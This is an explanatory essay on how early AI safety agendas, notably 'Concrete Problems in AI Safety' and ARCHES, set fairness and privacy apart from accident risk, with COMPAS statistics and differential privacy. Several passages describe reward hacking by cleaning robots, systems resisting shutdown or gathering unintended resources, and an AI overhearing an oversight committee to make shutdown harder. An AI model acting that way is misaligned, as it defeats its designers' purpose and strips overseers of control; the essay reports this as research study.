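# Fairness and Privacy in Early Machine Learning Safety Agendas

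## Fairness, privacy and accident risk in machine learning around 2016

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives a rule from data, rather than following one written by a programmer as in older methods. By 2016, courts, advertisers, hospitals and internet companies relied on such programs for decisions about people, and engineers were using them to control cars and robots. Researchers saw that a program might treat people worse because of their race or sex, or reveal personal information from the data it had learned from. It might also cause unintended damage because its designers had given it the wrong goal or had not foreseen the conditions it would meet.

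AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. Researchers have disagreed since 2016 about whether it should cover unfair treatment and leaks of personal data. In June of that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) expressed support for work on fairness and privacy but limited its own scope to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of a machine learning system. What this scope excluded depends on what fairness and privacy meant to the people working on them at the time.

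### Group fairness and its conflicting criteria

In this literature, fairness means that a system does not disadvantage people because of the group they belong to. Researchers test for group fairness by choosing a statistic and checking whether it is the same for each group. Several statistics are reasonable choices, but equalizing one can make another unequal.

The conflict came into the open over COMPAS, a scoring tool that Northpointe sold to American courts and prison authorities to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The tool used 137 questions, none of them about race. For *Machine Bias*, published on 23 May 2016, reporters at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up what each had done over the next two years. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of those who were black had received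 a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of those who were white. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have received a low score (47.7%, against 28.0% of black reoffenders).

Northpointe rejected the charge, arguing that the proper test was whether a high score meant the same thing for both groups. The tables in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* show that the tool did rather well by that test, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend.

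*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defined the rival standards exactly. Error rate balance, which ProPublica had in effect applied, requires each group to have the same rate of wrong flags among people who will not reoffend and the same rate of missed cases among people who will. Predictive parity, Northpointe's standard, requires flags to be right equally often in each group. Calibration applies a similar requirement to every score, so that a 7 means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Statistical parity requires the tool to flag the same proportion of each group. Chouldechova thought this reasonable for hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

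A small example shows why a designer cannot satisfy them all. Groups A and B each have 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will have the outcome that the designer wants to predict. In both groups, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) correctly flags 80% of the people who will have the outcome and mistakenly flags 20% of those who will not, so error rate balance holds exactly.

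| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have the outcome | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags (80% of them) | 40 | 16 |
| People who will not have the outcome | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong flags (20% of them) | 10 | 16 |
| Total flags | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

A flag is right 80% of the time in group A but only 50% of the time in group B. If a judge detained everyone who was flagged, half of the detentions in group B would be wrong. Suppose the designer fixes this by cutting the wrong flags in group B from 16 to 4 and keeping the 16 correct ones. A flag is then right 80% of the time in both groups, which is predictive parity. But the error rates are no longer balanced, because people who will never have the outcome have a 20% risk of a wrong flag in group A and a 5% risk in group B.

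The cause is arithmetic. Write *p* for the proportion of a group that will have the outcome (its base rate), PPV for the share of flags that are right, FPR for the rate of wrong flags and FNR for the rate of missed cases. Chouldechova pointed out that, for any classifier at all,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If a classifier's positive predictive value is the same in two groups but their base rates differ, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same across the groups unless its flags are never wrong. In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. ProPublica and Northpointe were therefore both right about the numbers but disagreed about which ones mattered.

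Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions, which were calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and even approximate versions require data close to one of those cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a human judge or a program. Kleinberg and his co-authors declined to recommend one criterion over another. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

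The algebra also does not address possible bias in the arrest data. ProPublica counted new arrests because nobody can observe all new crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from that difference in policing, and a tool can achieve predictive parity while reproducing the bias.

Kleinberg and colleagues released their theorem in September 2016, and Chouldechova (2016) released the first version of her analysis in October. Anyone writing a research agenda in June could use ProPublica's figures, but did not yet have these proofs that the competing fairness demands could not all be met.

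### Differential privacy and what models give away

Privacy researchers were better off, in that they had a definition most of them accepted. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an algorithm outputs. Let M be an algorithm with some randomness in it, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one person's record added or taken away. M is differentially private, at a level that two numbers ε and δ fix, if for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs

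Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding a person's record to the dataset makes no result more than about 10.5% likelier than it would have been without her. If an insurer uses the output to decide whether to raise her premium, and the chance of a rise was 10% without her record, it is at most about 11% with it. The inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged, so the chance cannot fall below about 9%. These limits hold whatever else the insurer knows about her. δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) advises keeping it below one divided by the number of records.

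Abadi and his co-authors, all but one of them at Google, showed how to train a neural network under such a limit. At each of many small training steps, every example in a random sample pulls the model's parameters in some direction. Their method caps the strength of each example's pull and adds random noise to the total before adjusting the parameters. It also tracks how much privacy the training has used up, and much of their contribution was a tighter way to calculate this. For one set of training conditions, the best earlier method of accounting gave an ε of about 9.34, which lets one record multiply the probability of a result by more than 11,000. Theirs gave 1.26, which reduces that factor to about 3.5.

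That October, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) made it clearer what such a limit guards against. Their paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, described an attack that requires only the ability to query a model. In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's record and works out whether it was in the training data. This is possible because models often respond differently to examples they were trained on. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, finding that someone's record was included reveals that the person has the disease. On models trained with 10,000 retail records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's commercial service and 74% against Amazon's. On Texas hospital discharge records, its accuracy exceeded 70%.

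Language models can leak training data more directly, because a model given the opening words of a memorised passage will sometimes reproduce the rest. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *VaultGemma* by giving models 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training passage and comparing the next 50 they produced with the original. They found some memorisation in every earlier model in Google's Gemma family but none in VaultGemma, which they had trained from the start with ε of at most 2.0. The protection makes the model less capable. It performs about as well as ordinary models did some five years before, and on one test of factual knowledge it scored 11 where a comparable Gemma model scored 40. The protection also applies to stretches of 1,024 tokens rather than to people, so someone whose details recur across many documents is less protected than the figure of 2.0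 suggests.

Membership inference has proved harder against language models than the early results might suggest. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to mount one of the strongest known attacks. Under ordinary training conditions, the attack scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

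Differential privacy covers less than the everyday word "privacy" does. Shokri and colleagues described a model that reveals a link between people's visible features and a genetic disease. Anyone who knows of the link can then guess at a stranger's health, whether or not the stranger's record was in the data. Limiting the influence of single records does not prevent this, and neither can the designer of an accurate model.

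### Who worked on safety, fairness and privacy

Before June 2016, the phrase "AI safety" was associated mainly with the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). They worried that an AI system might be given the wrong objective. A machine learning system is trained to raise a score, called its objective function; for a speech recogniser, this might be the proportion of words it gets right. If the score omits something people care about, the system may sacrifice that thing to raise the score. If the system were much more capable than any human, the mistake could be catastrophic and impossible to correct.

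Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that Bostrom and Yudkowsky came from outside machine learning. He found them thought-provoking but preferred to reason about the kind of systems engineers were already building. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the interview in August 2016 (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). Machine learning researchers had studied pieces of the problem, such as how a robot can explore without breaking things, but in scattered papers that made little reference to one another. Many of their colleagues dismissed the larger worry. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, likened it to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Some people in industry did take it seriously. Google had set up an ethics board because the founders of DeepMind, a company it was buying, insisted on one,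 and Bostrom reportedly sat on it.

Research on fairness drew on several disciplines. Chouldechova took some of her criteria from educational and psychological testing, and she cited lawyers and criminologists alongside computer scientists. Peter Asaro, a media scholar at The New School, recalled in Public Seminar that critics and sociologists of technology had built up a literature in the 2010s on how automated systems treat the poor and minorities, and that an annual Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference on fairness, accountability and transparency began only in 2018. This work, together with research on privacy and on the social effects of AI in use, grew into a community now called AI ethics. Asaro considers it more a mix of perspectives than a field.

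Technical work on privacy belonged to cryptography and computer security, which had their own venues and literature. Abadi and colleagues presented their method in October 2016 at the ACM's computer security conference in Vienna. But most of them worked at the same company as Amodei and his co-author Chris Olah, and they released their paper within weeks of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The same incident could be treated as a safety problem or a fairness problem. Google's photo software had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and Amodei told Baum that this had helped strengthen his interest in safety. The White House discussed the incident in an October 2016 report under the heading of justice, fairness and accountability.

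### The events of 2016

That report followed a series of public workshops whose programme shows how officials divided the subject. Fortune (2016) reported on 3 May that Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, had announced four of them. Inside Privacy (2016) lists "Safety and Control" in Pittsburgh on 28 June and "Social and Economic Implications" in New York on 7 July. The White House had therefore scheduled safety and social effects for separate days and cities weeks before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, so the division did not originate with that paper.

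*Machine Bias* came out on 23 May. The first workshop, on law and governance, took place in Seattle the next day. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the speakers included Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research. She soon became a prominent critic of the attention that superintelligence was getting. A workshop on AI for social good followed in Washington on 7 June, and organisers added a fifth event, held at Stanford on 23 June.

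*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also appeared in June. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Amodei as a speaker at a technical meeting in Pittsburgh on 27 June, the day before the public workshop. The hosts thought of safety in engineering terms. Their example, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), was a self-driving vehicle in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. But the public programme also included Anupam Datta, who worked on testing opaque algorithms. The White House later cited this work in its discussion of fairness.

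Nine days later, on 7 July, Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the first AI Now symposium at New York University. It focused on decisions due in the next five to ten years, according to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*. About 100 experts met privately, and the evening was open to the public. According to the AI Now Institute, they discussed inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare.

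The White House published its conclusions on 12 October, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Council held that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, and that the best way to prepare for such risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already present. It associated fairness with decisions about people and safety with the control of physical equipment, but added, "At a technical level, the challenges of fairness and safety are related." In both, practitioners try to prevent unintended results and to gather evidence that such results are unlikely.

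The Council borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. A company trains a model to detect false names, and the model learns that a first name appearing only once in the data is probably invented. The rule works for the population as a whole, but the system rejects the real names of people from a small ethnic group with its own first names. This happens even though the data represent the population accurately and no one at the company intended harm.

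## How "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set fairness and privacy aside

Amodei and colleagues wanted a general account of harm that designers cause unintentionally, as in Hardt's example. They called such harm an "accident."

### What the authors meant by an accident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident three times, in different words. The abstract defines it as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI ...". The introduction adds the causes, which are a wrong objective function, carelessness about the learning process, and other mistakes in implementing machine learning. In the overview, an accident is a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but her system produced harmful results that she did not expect.

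All three versions require harm and measure the system against what its designer intended. The definition therefore excludes deliberate misuse, as well as harm that the designer foresaw and accepted, such as the loss of jobs to a machine that works exactly as planned. None of the versions limits the harm to injury or property damage.

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. In some cases the designer writes the wrong objective, so the system does harm even with unlimited data and perfect learning. One result can be a side effect, which is harm to something the objective leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase if that is the quickest way. Another result can be reward hacking, in which the system scores well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example,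 a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision.

In other cases the designer knows the right objective but lacks the resources to check it often. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this the problem of scalable oversight. In the paper's example, a robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor, so it has to generalise from a few answers.

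The remaining problems arise when the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. Safe exploration is the problem of trying new things without causing a disaster. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. For example, a robot that learned to clean in a factory might use the same harsh chemicals in an office.

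### The scope statement and the list of related problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions privacy, security and fairness in its first paragraph, in a list of worries about AI that also includes its economic, military and longer-term effects. The paper states its scope directly afterwards. "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy," Amodei and colleagues wrote, but they would discuss "another class of problem", accidents, which they believed was "also relevant" to AI's effects on society. The word "also" suggests that in June 2016 they saw the social concerns as the established subjects and accidents as an addition that needed defending. They did not explain at this point what made fairness a different class of problem.

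The excluded subjects come back near the end of the paper, in a list of six topics with a question for each.

| Topic | Question | Works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | How can we ensure privacy when machine learning uses sensitive data, such as medical data? | 2 |
| Fairness | "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?" | 6 |
| Security | What can an adversary do to a machine learning system? | 6 |
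| Abuse | How do we stop people from using such systems to attack or harm others? | 1 |
| Transparency | How can we understand what complicated systems are doing? | 4 |
| Policy | How do we predict and respond to the economic and social consequences? | 4 |

A footnote in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes security, where someone attacks another party's system (for example, a criminal fools a face recognition system), from abuse, where someone uses their own system to attack (for example, a criminal trains a program to break into websites).

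The questions that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists under privacy and fairness are narrower than they look. On privacy, it cites a survey of differential privacy and a paper by Abadi and colleagues that was then in press. The concern was what a model reveals about its training data. The fairness citations are largely about building classifiers that do not discriminate. The bibliography does not include ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which had been published four weeks earlier.

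Amodei and colleagues wrote that many of the listed topics "are closely related to or overlap with the issue of accidents". They called research on all six topics urgent and promising, and expected useful connections with the problems in their own paper.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also uses the word "safety" inconsistently. The introduction equates reducing accident risk with what the public calls "AI safety", which excludes fairness. Yet fairness appears in the list of six problems headed "Related Problems in Safety", which counts it as a safety problem alongside accidents. A later writer could quote the paper in support of either usage.

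### The line against superintelligence

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also avoided arguing from extreme cases, such as a superintelligent system with a badly specified objective. Much of the public discussion of accidents had been about such cases, but Amodei and colleagues thought that arguing from them was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. They acknowledged the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both studied the risks of very advanced AI, but observed that neither had done much to apply its work to modern machine learning.

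This boundary differs in kind from the one around fairness. A catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal fits the definition of an accident, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" rejected a way of studying it. In a 2016 talk about the paper, Amodei described the long-term fears as extreme versions of accident risk, and gave Bostrom's example of a machine that makes so many paper clips that it takes over the world. He thought it was too early to work on such machines directly, since nobody knew what they would look like, but he held that a principled approach to the safety of present systems was the correct response to worries about the far future. He also amended Andrew Ng's joke, saying that perhaps we need not worry about overpopulation on Mars, but we can study overpopulation on Earth, and some of what we learn may apply to Mars if we ever go there.

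He said much the same to Baum in the interview that Conn published. He thought the scenarios Bostrom describes would come about through side effects and reward hacking in a system more capable than any human. A year later, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he explained that he tried to think about what can go wrong with a system rather than how powerful it is. He said the wrong objective could cause trouble in a program playing a video game, a cleaning robot or a machine as intelligent as a person. He saw no reason in principle why the worst case could not destroy humanity, but he disagreed with people who thought this was the likely outcome.

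"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" expected that work on practical problems, such as keeping a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase or putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, would eventually help with safety in the far future. For fairness and privacy, it predicted only a "fruitful intersection".

### Fairness problems among the examples

The body of the paper nevertheless includes problems that fairness researchers study, most of them in the discussion of distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues mentioned a language model that outputs offensive text while rating it as harmless, and a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that no human checks the case. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei told Baum that Google's photo software had failed in the same way. He said it had been trained on pictures of white people, so it should have treated a darker face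 as unfamiliar and been cautious about labelling it. He also said he had seen speech recognisers perform very well with unaccented American speakers and terribly with accented ones.

The paper proposes an experiment on the accent problem, in which researchers would train a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and then test it on noisy and accented speech. Systems of the time made many mistakes on such speech and were usually overconfident about them. The aim was "well-calibrated results (if not necessarily good results)". Suppose a recogniser gets 95% of words right for speakers with one accent and 70% for speakers with another. If it reports 95% confidence in its transcriptions of the first group and 70% in those of the second, it passes the test, although the second group's error rate is still six times as high. Chouldechova's fairness criteria include both calibration and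 equal error rates, and a recogniser could succeed in this experiment with very unequal error rates.

Some of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues reviewed would reduce the errors themselves. Write p₀(x) for how common an input x is in the training data and p\*(x) for how common it is in use. One method gives each training example a weight of

p\*(x) / p₀(x).

If an accent makes up 5% of the training recordings but 30% of the speech the system will hear, each recording in that accent is given a weight of six, and every other recording a weight of about 0.74. The recogniser then learns as though it had heard the accents in the right proportions. The method assumes that the correct output for a given input is the same in training and in use, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes as a strong and untestable assumption. The method also becomes unreliable when the two distributions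 are far apart, and it can't help if the accent never occurs in training, because there are no recordings to weight. A simpler approach is to train on several kinds of data at once, which one of the paper's authors had found to work for speech.

Reweighting shows where fairness problems differ from distributional shift. In Hardt's example, the training data already match the population, so the ratio is 1 for every name and the method changes nothing. The small ethnic group loses out because it is small, even though there is no shift.

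The discussion of side effects comes closer to fairness in principle. Amodei and colleagues explained that their real aim was to avoid negative externalities, the economists' term for harms that an activity imposes on other people. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to prevent it. Ideally, a system would understand everyone its actions affect and avoid harming their interests. Those people could include a patient whose records leak as well as the owner of a broken vase.

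However, the more developed proposals for limiting side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were about change to the environment. The simplest is to penalise the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the environment's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. The paper notes that this would fail because the robot would also resist changes made by anyone else in the room. A better version penalises the difference between the results of the robot's actions and what would have happened had it stood still. The paper argues that side effects will probably be harmful on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. That is reasonable when the concern is a robot breaking vases in an office. But where existing arrangements disadvantage a group, a system that reproduces them makes no change and incurs no penalty.

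### Recommendations and direct control

Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only give people a recommendation "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", a claim that fits badly with these examples. They made it while discussing greater autonomy, one of three trends they listed as making accidents a growing concern. The other two were the promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and the increasing complexity of systems and environments. Their example of a low-risk system was a speech system, which they contrasted with machines that control industrial processes, where people may be unable to correct or oversee the damage. In his talk, Amodei said more loosely that with classifiers things can't, in some sense, be very bad, although the results can be extremely offensive.

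COMPAS only gives recommendations to a judge, who decides what to do about the defendant, but a wrong score could help keep someone in jail.

The argument in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" depends on a person being there to catch the mistake. A judge may well notice an odd score, but she sees one defendant at a time and couldn't tell from a single file that the tool wrongly flags black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. ProPublica's reporters needed thousands of records to find this. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard against unfairness between groups than against a robot's mistake with a wet mop, which a person can spot at a glance.

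"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" allows for exceptions with "typically" and "relatively", and its claim that systems which only make recommendations have limited potential for harm is reasonable for dictation software. But as a guide to which systems safety researchers should study, the claim directs attention away from the kind of tool that had been in the news a month earlier. It also fits poorly with the paper's own example of a confident wrong diagnosis, which causes harm because nobody questions the recommendation.

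### The authors' reasons for a narrow scope

The best case for the narrow scope starts from what machine learning researchers could work on in 2016. OpenAI, one of the organisations involved, acknowledged in its announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research was possible at all. Google's Olah (2016) complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". A short list of problems accompanied by experiments addressed both concerns.

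The experiments are quite modest. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggested a simulated room in which a robot must move a block past some vases. The experimenter rearranges the obstacles on every run, so the robot cannot memorise them, and checks whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. For scalable oversight, they suggested a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, in which the system sees its reward in only a random 10% of attempts. Developers had already built some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, by the time of OpenAI's announcement. Amodei told Baum, in the interview that Conn published, that he cared most about this kind of testing, in which one guesses that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that part of the guess was right, and tries again.

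"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also treated accidents as having common causes. Although designers could fix each broken vase case by case, a painting robot and a cleaning robot both need to avoid knocking over furniture, so Amodei and colleagues hoped that what a system learned about side effects in one task would transfer to others. They similarly traced reward hacking to general conditions, such as a robot's partial view of the room it is supposed to clean. A paper organised around shared causes has some reason to leave out problems with different ones. Amodei and colleagues did not make this argument about fairness, but they could have. Their definition of an accident takes the designer's goal as given and concerns the system's failure to meet it, whereas Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what the goal should have been.

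Another reason was the division of labour. Amodei told Baum, in the interview that Conn published, that research is a process of specialisation and that not everyone can work on everything. Some of his colleagues were most interested in fairness or economic effects, and he was interested in both. He said he had never met anyone who thought unfair treatment by AI systems was not worth preventing. He did not mind if much of the field ignored social effects, as long as enough people worked on them, though he thought too few had until recently. The literature partly supports him. According to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", there was little earlier work on side effects or reward hacking, while fairness already had its own researchers.

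*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), notes on a discussion with him the following summer, adds an argument about incentives. Amodei was asked why companies would not do this work anyway, since they too want systems that behave as intended. He replied that research on safety and transparency is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so people tend to invest too little in it. He wanted safety research to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for someone with no interest in the distant future. His example was a method for goals that nobody can write as a formula. People pick the better of two short video clips of a system's behaviour, and a model learns to predict their choices.

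The approach was popular with people who seldom agreed. Amodei told Baum that both the press and those who worried about long-term risk had liked the paper. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of such worries, liked it too. A news article quoted him as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

These are good reasons for writing a paper about accidents, but weaker reasons for treating "AI safety" and accident prevention as the same thing. The appeal to concreteness is the least convincing, because Olah himself described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would become important in future systems. ProPublica, by contrast, had already published measurements of unequal error rates in a product that courts were using, although the manufacturer disputed its analysis. The five problems were concrete in the sense that researchers could start experimenting on them immediately,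 but fairness researchers could do the same with the Broward County data.

### Broader plans from 2015 and 2016

A wider agenda already existed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out priorities that had first appeared in 2015 and formed the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It covered the economy first, then law and ethics, including autonomous weapons, liability for self-driving cars and privacy, and finally computer science.

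The computer science part of the earlier agenda introduced ideas that the 2016 paper developed. Russell and colleagues pointed out that a proof that a system is correct has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a system can still do harm if the assumptions φ are false in the real world, which is roughly what Amodei and colleagues studied as distributional shift. It can also do harm if the requirements ψ are the wrong ones. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to pick up as much dirt as possible will empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again, which the 2016 paper would call reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues accurately described the earlier agenda as covering several other topics besides a briefer discussion of accidents.

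Russell and colleagues also included superintelligence. A long section on future systems covers machines that might resist being switched off or gather resources their designers never meant them to have. They argued that such systems were worth studying as long as the chance of building them was more than negligible, just as a modest chance of fire justifies insuring a house.

Privacy means different things in the two agendas. Amodei and his co-authors asked how to protect sensitive data that a model learns from. Russell and colleagues asked what should happen to the right to privacy when AI can interpret data from surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails. Differential privacy helps with the first problem but does little about the second, because there the system is working as intended and the person being observed may not be in the training data.

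Russell and colleagues' broader 2015 agenda said less about fairness than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which included a question on the subject and six references. The 2015 agenda covered the social effects of AI, but it mentioned race, class and gender only once, in a passage on jobs warning that automation might widen income gaps along those lines. It had no heading for discrimination by AI systems, a problem that ProPublica made famous the next year.

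The United States government discussed fairness at greater length but kept it separate from safety. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (October 2016) contains seven strategies for federally funded research. Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal implications, includes a subsection on fairness, transparency and accountability by design, in which the Council asked scientists to study how far they can build justice and fairness into a system. The plan gives privacy one sentence there and refers readers to a separate national strategy. Strategy 4, on safety and security, lists challenges that include unfamiliar environments and goals that do not match what the programmer intended. A footnote cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the agenda by Russell and his co-authors.

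The National Science and Technology Council divided these subjects differently from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It put security in the same strategy as safety, whereas Amodei and his co-authors had listed security among the subjects they left out. It also gave long-term safety its own subsection, on systems that might rewrite their own software. The Council discussed transparency under ethics, so that people could examine a system for bias, and again under safety, so that doctors could justify a diagnosis. Speech recognisers that fail on heavy accents appear in Strategy 2, on collaboration between humans and AI, as a limitation of current technology rather than under ethics or safety.

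The Council's treatment of the 2015 agenda is even odder. In the computer science part of that agenda, Russell and colleagues wrote that engineers who want a system to behave well must first decide what good behaviour means in each application, and that this ethical question is tied to what their techniques can achieve. The Council quoted the passage in its strategy on ethics, and so placed an argument that ethical and technical questions belong together on the ethical side of a division between them.

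This division probably did not come from the paper by Amodei and his co-authors. Officials commissioned the plan on 15 June 2016, six days before OpenAI announced the paper, and the White House workshops had already followed much the same division. The division lasted. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reuses text from the 2016 plan and from a 2019 revision, whose strategies the government judged still broadly valid.

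## How later safety agendas treated fairness and privacy

Safety researchers wrote more agendas over the next five years, and many of the same people took part. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of toy environments for testing learning programs, including one for studying whether a program modifies itself. The next year Leike led an agenda on reward modelling, in which a system learns from people's feedback what to count as success. One of his co-authors, David Krueger, later wrote a much broader agenda with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, titled *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They described 29 research directions and asked how each might help to prevent human extinction.

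### Fairness as a "non-safety" issue in ARCHES

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoided extreme scenarios in order to be concrete. Four years later, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical agenda that discussed the risk of extinction at length. One reason they gave, citing "Concrete Problems", was that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems of safety and ethics, so researchers explain it in terms of those problems. They did not object, because they hoped the overlap would lead to collaboration, but they wanted to discuss extinction directly.

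In their preface, Critch and Krueger admitted that they "neglect many non-existential safety and social issues", and explained that they did so to keep the report focused, not because they thought such issues unimportant. They left out both fairness and small accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase, because neither could cause human extinction, whereas Amodei and colleagues had left out fairness in 2016 but covered such accidents.

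Critch and Krueger classed fairness, accountability and transparency as "non-safety issues", because many of the problems under those headings pose no immediate and direct risk to people's bodies or property. In their terms, a self-driving car that might kill someone does have a safety problem, and a solution might carry over to more powerful systems. Their label partly reflected how other people use the word "safety", since they added that such fairness, accountability and transparency problems are "not often considered AI safety problems".

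The test is stricter than the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose definition of an accident does not mention physical harm. The stricter test would exclude one of that paper's examples, the language model that outputs offensive text. A man who stays in jail because of a wrong COMPAS score is a borderline case, since he has lost his liberty rather than his health or property.

Critch and Krueger nevertheless expected fairness to matter more as systems became more powerful. They compared AI with human institutions, which can endanger the public when people govern them badly. Much of ARCHES is about systems that serve many people or organisations at once. If only one company can control a powerful system, its rivals have a reason to race to build their own and to take risks in doing so. Sharing control among several parties removes some of that pressure. A committee drawn from several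 institutions is also less likely to accept a danger that one of them alone would tolerate. Fair representation of different views is one benefit that might persuade institutions to join.

Fairness in this sense means giving each party a say, which is different from having equal error rates for black and white defendants. The comparison with institutions gives only a general idea of how unequal error rates might grow into a threat to everyone.

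### New uses for fairness and privacy methods

ARCHES includes a research direction on privacy, but it protects the people in charge of the AI system. Critch and Krueger imagined a committee that oversees a powerful system and meets to discuss its performance. One member suspects that the system has the wrong goals and that the committee should shut it down. She may say nothing, because if she proposes a shutdown and loses the vote, the system might find out and make a later shutdown harder. The committee needs a way to talk without the system overhearing, or at least without it acting on what it hears.

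Critch and Krueger would first use secure rooms and computer security to keep the committee's private discussions from the system. As a fallback, they proposed designing the system to ignore those discussions even if it sees them. They pointed out that fairness researchers had already worked on a similar problem, how to keep people's race from influencing a program's assessment of them. They named three methods to build on. One makes a program as useful as possible within a fairness constraint, another adjusts a finished program to remove a particular kind of discrimination, and the third traces the causal paths by which a characteristic such as race affects a decision and blocks the discriminatory ones.

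The resemblance is easy to see in symbols. Error rate balance, the standard that ProPublica in effect applied to COMPAS, requires that

Pr(flag | outcome, group) = Pr(flag | outcome).

Among people with the same outcome, in other words, their group makes no difference to the chance of a flag. For the committee, a rule of the same form would be

Pr(action | instructions, discussion) = Pr(action | instructions).

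The system may respond to the instructions that the committee finally gives it, but the argument that led to them makes no further difference.

Critch and Krueger suggested that if members also want privacy as individuals, researchers might adapt differential privacy so that a new member can join without revealing too much about her influence on decisions. They raised differential privacy again for disputes among the parties who share a system. Each party could tell the system in confidence what it wants and believes, and the system would look for a plan that all of them can accept without revealing what any of them had said.

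Adapting the method to a committee would not be easy. Limiting each person's influence suits a hospital database with thousands of patients, but committee members are supposed to influence decisions. Under a strict limit, no member could ever cast the deciding vote. Critch and Krueger qualified their suggestion with "perhaps".

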